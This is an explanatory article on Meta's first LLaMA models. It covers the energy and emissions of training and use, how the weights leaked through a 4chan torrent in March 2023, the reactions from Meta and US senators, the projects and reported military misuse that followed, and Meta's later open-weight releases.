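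The French company Mistral AI published a broader study of its model Mistral Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2eq and 281,000 cubic metres of water, including the manufacture of servers. It recommends using location-based accounting and including processors and cooling as well as GPUs. The figures are hard to compare with LLaMA's because Mistral introduces them as the footprint of training but then describes them as the impact "after 18 months of usage". TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create* reports that training and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, but doesn't separate the two. Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on the study, adds that hardware makes up a significant share but that data on it are scarce.

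### Whether the release saved emissions

Touvron and colleagues hoped that releasing LLaMA would reduce future emissions, since "the training is already done" and some of the models are small enough to run on a single GPU. Whether it did depends on a simple balance:

net saving = avoided training − further training − added use

Avoided training means runs that other developers would have carried out if they hadn't had LLaMA. The potential saving is large, because a laboratory that repeated the whole project would have used another 2,638 MWh. But many people who downloaded the weights could never have paid for such a run, and a download saves no energy if the person wouldn't have trained a model anyway. This term is very hard to estimate because nobody records training runs that didn't happen.

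People who have a model's weights can train it further. Adapting it to follow instructions can take very little computation, and many people did this with LLaMA after the leak. Further training can also take much more computation, as when the developers of Apertus 1.5 continued training their existing models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and used about 1,100 MWh in the logged runs. That was much less than the roughly 5,000 MWh used to train the previous version from scratch, but more than LLaMA's four final runs used.

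Added use is easier to quantify. Morrison and colleagues ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one H100 and measured the energy for 2,400 chat requests. By their results, a LLaMA of the same size would emit as much as its training did, 23 tonnes, after answering between 400 million and 5 billion requests. The range is wide because a GPU works most efficiently when it answers many requests at once. When requests arrived one per second, each took about 12 times as much energy as when all 2,400 arrived together.

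Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on a server for 18 days at about 558 requests an hour, and roughly three quarters of the electricity went into keeping the model in memory. Releasing a model's weights encourages people to run many small, scattered copies, which handle far fewer requests. A person who runs LLaMA 7B at home for a few questions a day uses little energy in total, but more per answer than a busy service would with the same model. Running the small model can still save energy when it replaces a much larger one.

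*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) accepts that shared models can save emissions, but only if people reuse them far more often than developers update them. Meta updated LLaMA quickly, training Llama 2 within the same year and later using far more energy to train Llama 3, so the release didn't spare even Meta further training. Morrison and colleagues suspect a case of Jevons' paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption. The release may well have spared some research groups a training run of their own, but it is unlikely to have lowered emissions overall.

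## How the weights leaked and what followed

In early 2023 Meta's executives disagreed over whether to release LLaMA openly, according to The New York Times (2023), which relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The Paris team, which then called the model Genesis, wanted to publish it as open source. The company's legal and policy staff objected, reminding Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on its platforms. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open release could attract regulators' attention. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, had always argued that outside developers would improve open technology faster, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals.

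In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, an open model trained on scientific texts. It shut down the public demo after three days because the model cited papers that didn't exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that LeCun later said Meta restricted LLaMA because of the hostile reaction to Galactica.

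Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, with access granted case by case. According to The New York Times, Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. It is unclear how carefully Meta vetted applicants, but Reddit users cited by The Decoder said the company asked few questions.

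Each approved applicant received the complete files, so the gate held only as long as every one of them kept the files private. If each of 4,000 recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would have been:

1 − 0.999^4000 ≈ 98%

### The torrent and the mirror

A user of the online forum 4chan posted a torrent of the weights on Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give this date. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in Europe and America too. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the files from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

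Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who had earlier created the Books3 dataset, was one of those who started the download, which was going to take more than 16 hours. In an interview transcript he posted under the username shawwn, he says he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. Meta had sent it to the leaker, who had apparently left it in the torrent by accident. Presser used the link to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with them within about half an hour.

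He shared the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service with no download fees, run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and changed his download script to use the copy. He assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA this way. He also thought that Meta could identify the leaker by checking the link against its records.

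Training the 65B model took about a million GPU-hours, but its weights take up only 130 gigabytes, which anyone could download in ten minutes at the speed Presser reports. All four models total about 235 gigabytes and would take 18 minutes, which fits his account.

### Meta's response

Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the company also said it would continue its open research.

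At the same time, Meta tried to get copies taken down. In a copyright notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove llama-dl, the repository with Presser's script. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of his. This removed one convenient way to get the weights but did not affect the torrent or the files people already had.

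On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use LLaMA on Meta's servers instead of sending them the weights. They wanted answers by 15 June.

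VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science. The company doesn't appear to have published a written reply to the letter. A week after the letter, VentureBeat cited a report that Meta was already preparing to make the next version commercially available. Adam Thierer, an analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called the letter a threat to open source.

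### What people built on LLaMA

Three well-known projects appeared within four weeks of the leak. Only work that depended on unapproved copies can count as a result of it.

| Project | Date | Reported cost | How its makers got LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March 2023 | No training needed | Unclear |
| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | Under $600 | Approved access |
| Vicuna | 30 March 2023 | About $300 | Unclear |

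The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. The program can store each parameter in about four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the 7B model from 13 gigabytes to about four. Willison noted on 14 March, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, that LLaMA was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one second per token. The program came without the weights, so users had to get them elsewhere. Gerganov could have written it without the leak, but most of the hobbyists who used it in those weeks probably had leaked files.

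*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford University researchers trained the 7B model further on 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, because Meta hadn't trained the original to follow requests. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. According to Willison, the training took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. The original 7B run took more than 82,000 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, credited much of the result to LLaMA itself in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). VentureBeat reported that Stanford had Meta's approval to use the weights, so Alpaca didn't result from the leak.

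Vicuna's makers, a group from several American universities, trained the 13B LLaMA model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. To respect Meta's licence, they first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Running Vicuna therefore required the original files, which the leak had made much easier to get. The group's care over the licence suggests that Meta had approved its access to the weights, but doesn't prove it.

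### The evidence of misuse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block abusive users and correct weaknesses. Once strangers have the weights, it can do none of this, and it can't recall the weights. This was the senators' main argument. They added that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money. Goldman reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

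Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written about ten days after the announcement. They knew of no documented malicious use of slightly weaker models such as GPT-J outside a research study, although such models had been public for years. They also doubted that the cost of writing text limits spammers, arguing that the harder task is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still missing after a few months.

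Three months later, the senators cited only two examples of what people had done with LLaMA: automated Tinder conversations and the Alpaca demo, which Stanford had taken offline. The senators attributed the shutdown to the demo's false and troubling answers, while Taori and colleagues mentioned hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The senators' other examples of abuse involved ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. So few examples of LLaMA misuse support Narayanan and Kapoor, but only to a degree, because people who run a model privately leave no records to audit.

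The most serious documented case appears in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The Reuters article reported that six Chinese researchers had turned a 13B Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

The ChatBIT researchers almost certainly used the original LLaMA, though reports differ. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July. Another version of the Reuters text, in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024) also names Llama 2 in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, but cites the original LLaMA paper and a training set of one trillion tokens,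 which matches the first 13B model. The ChatBIT researchers write "LLaMA-13B" in the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

The team may therefore have built ChatBIT from leaked files, although it included university researchers who could have applied for access. The team didn't need the leak, since by 2024 it could have downloaded Llama 2 freely.

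ChatBIT's military value is also uncertain, because Reuters couldn't confirm what the tool could do and the researchers didn't say whether anyone was using it. The team trained it on about 100,000 dialogues collected online. It beat Vicuna-13B by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, which is a modest lead for a specialised model over a general chatbot. Joelle Pineau of Meta told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That is a weaker reason for doubt, because it compares fine-tuning with training from scratch, and Alpaca had needed only 52,000 examples.

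Other Chinese defence projects used Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. Cheung describes a simulation by researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 helped choose how to jam enemy radar and raised the strategy's score by 25% to 31%. Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, judges that the Chinese military has very likely used models from several foreign and domestic developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Meta said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Fortune (2024) noted that within days of the Reuters report, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security.

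### Benefits for research and competition

Presser expected the gains to exceed the harms by at least ten to one. He offered no data for the ratio but argued that misuse takes talent and time that criminals tend to lack, and that personal assistants and tutors would benefit almost everyone. The senators accepted part of the case for openness. They wrote that access to a full model allows research and testing that closed systems make difficult, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. After the leak, developers made similar arguments to LeCun and other Meta leaders, for example that a law firm could train its own specialised model and keep the rights to it.

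The leak helped individuals more than companies. The files were still under a noncommercial licence, so a law firm that built a service on them would have risked a dispute with Meta. Commercial competitors had to wait for models with more permissive terms. Approved access was sometimes enough for research, as it was for Alpaca. Hashimoto didn't expect Alpaca to change the dynamics between the companies that sell language models. The clearest benefit was that many people whom Meta hadn't approved could now study and modify a strong model at home.

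### How much the leak changed

Other large open models came before LLaMA, and more followed in 2023. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B as predecessors. Presser was wrong to say that the largest public model had 20 billion parameters, since BLOOM has 176 billion. The Decoder suggested that the leak might not be the main story, because Meta had reportedly given access readily and other groups were working on open models.

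Touvron and colleagues considered none of the earlier open models, whatever their size, competitive with Chinchilla. Better alternatives arrived in May 2023, when the American company MosaicML released MPT-7B, which was similar in quality to LLaMA 7B and licensed for commercial use, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released the larger Falcon 40B. Llama 2 followed in July.

The leak therefore probably gave the public a strong language model two to five months early. That limits how much harm or good anyone can attribute to the leak, unless it also caused Meta to open Llama 2.

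### Meta's releases after the leak

LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. Developers wrote to him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, urging them to open the model, and the leaders began weekly calls about what to do with the next one. Zuckerberg made the final decision. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, said the failed attempt to keep the first model closed was like Swiss cheese.

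These accounts suggest that the leak influenced Llama 2, but was not the only influence. LeCun and the Paris team had wanted an open release before the leak, and Meta still needed to catch up with its rivals. LeCun was also recalling the events more than a year later, as an advocate of the side that won. The leak most likely strengthened the existing argument for open release by showing how many people wanted the weights.

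The leak is harder to connect with Meta's later choices. The company kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, then returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg justified the return by warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies, institutions or governments.

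Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, on 15 October (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta gave this version additional safety training so that it would resist misuse even without a larger system's safeguards. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) says the model is probably a retrained Muse Spark 1.2 that lost about one point on a general capability index. Days earlier, Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

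The licence for Muse Spark Open allows internal research and use but sets conditions for products. Developers must display "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable use policy, and companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and derived models. Lambert expects many users to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.
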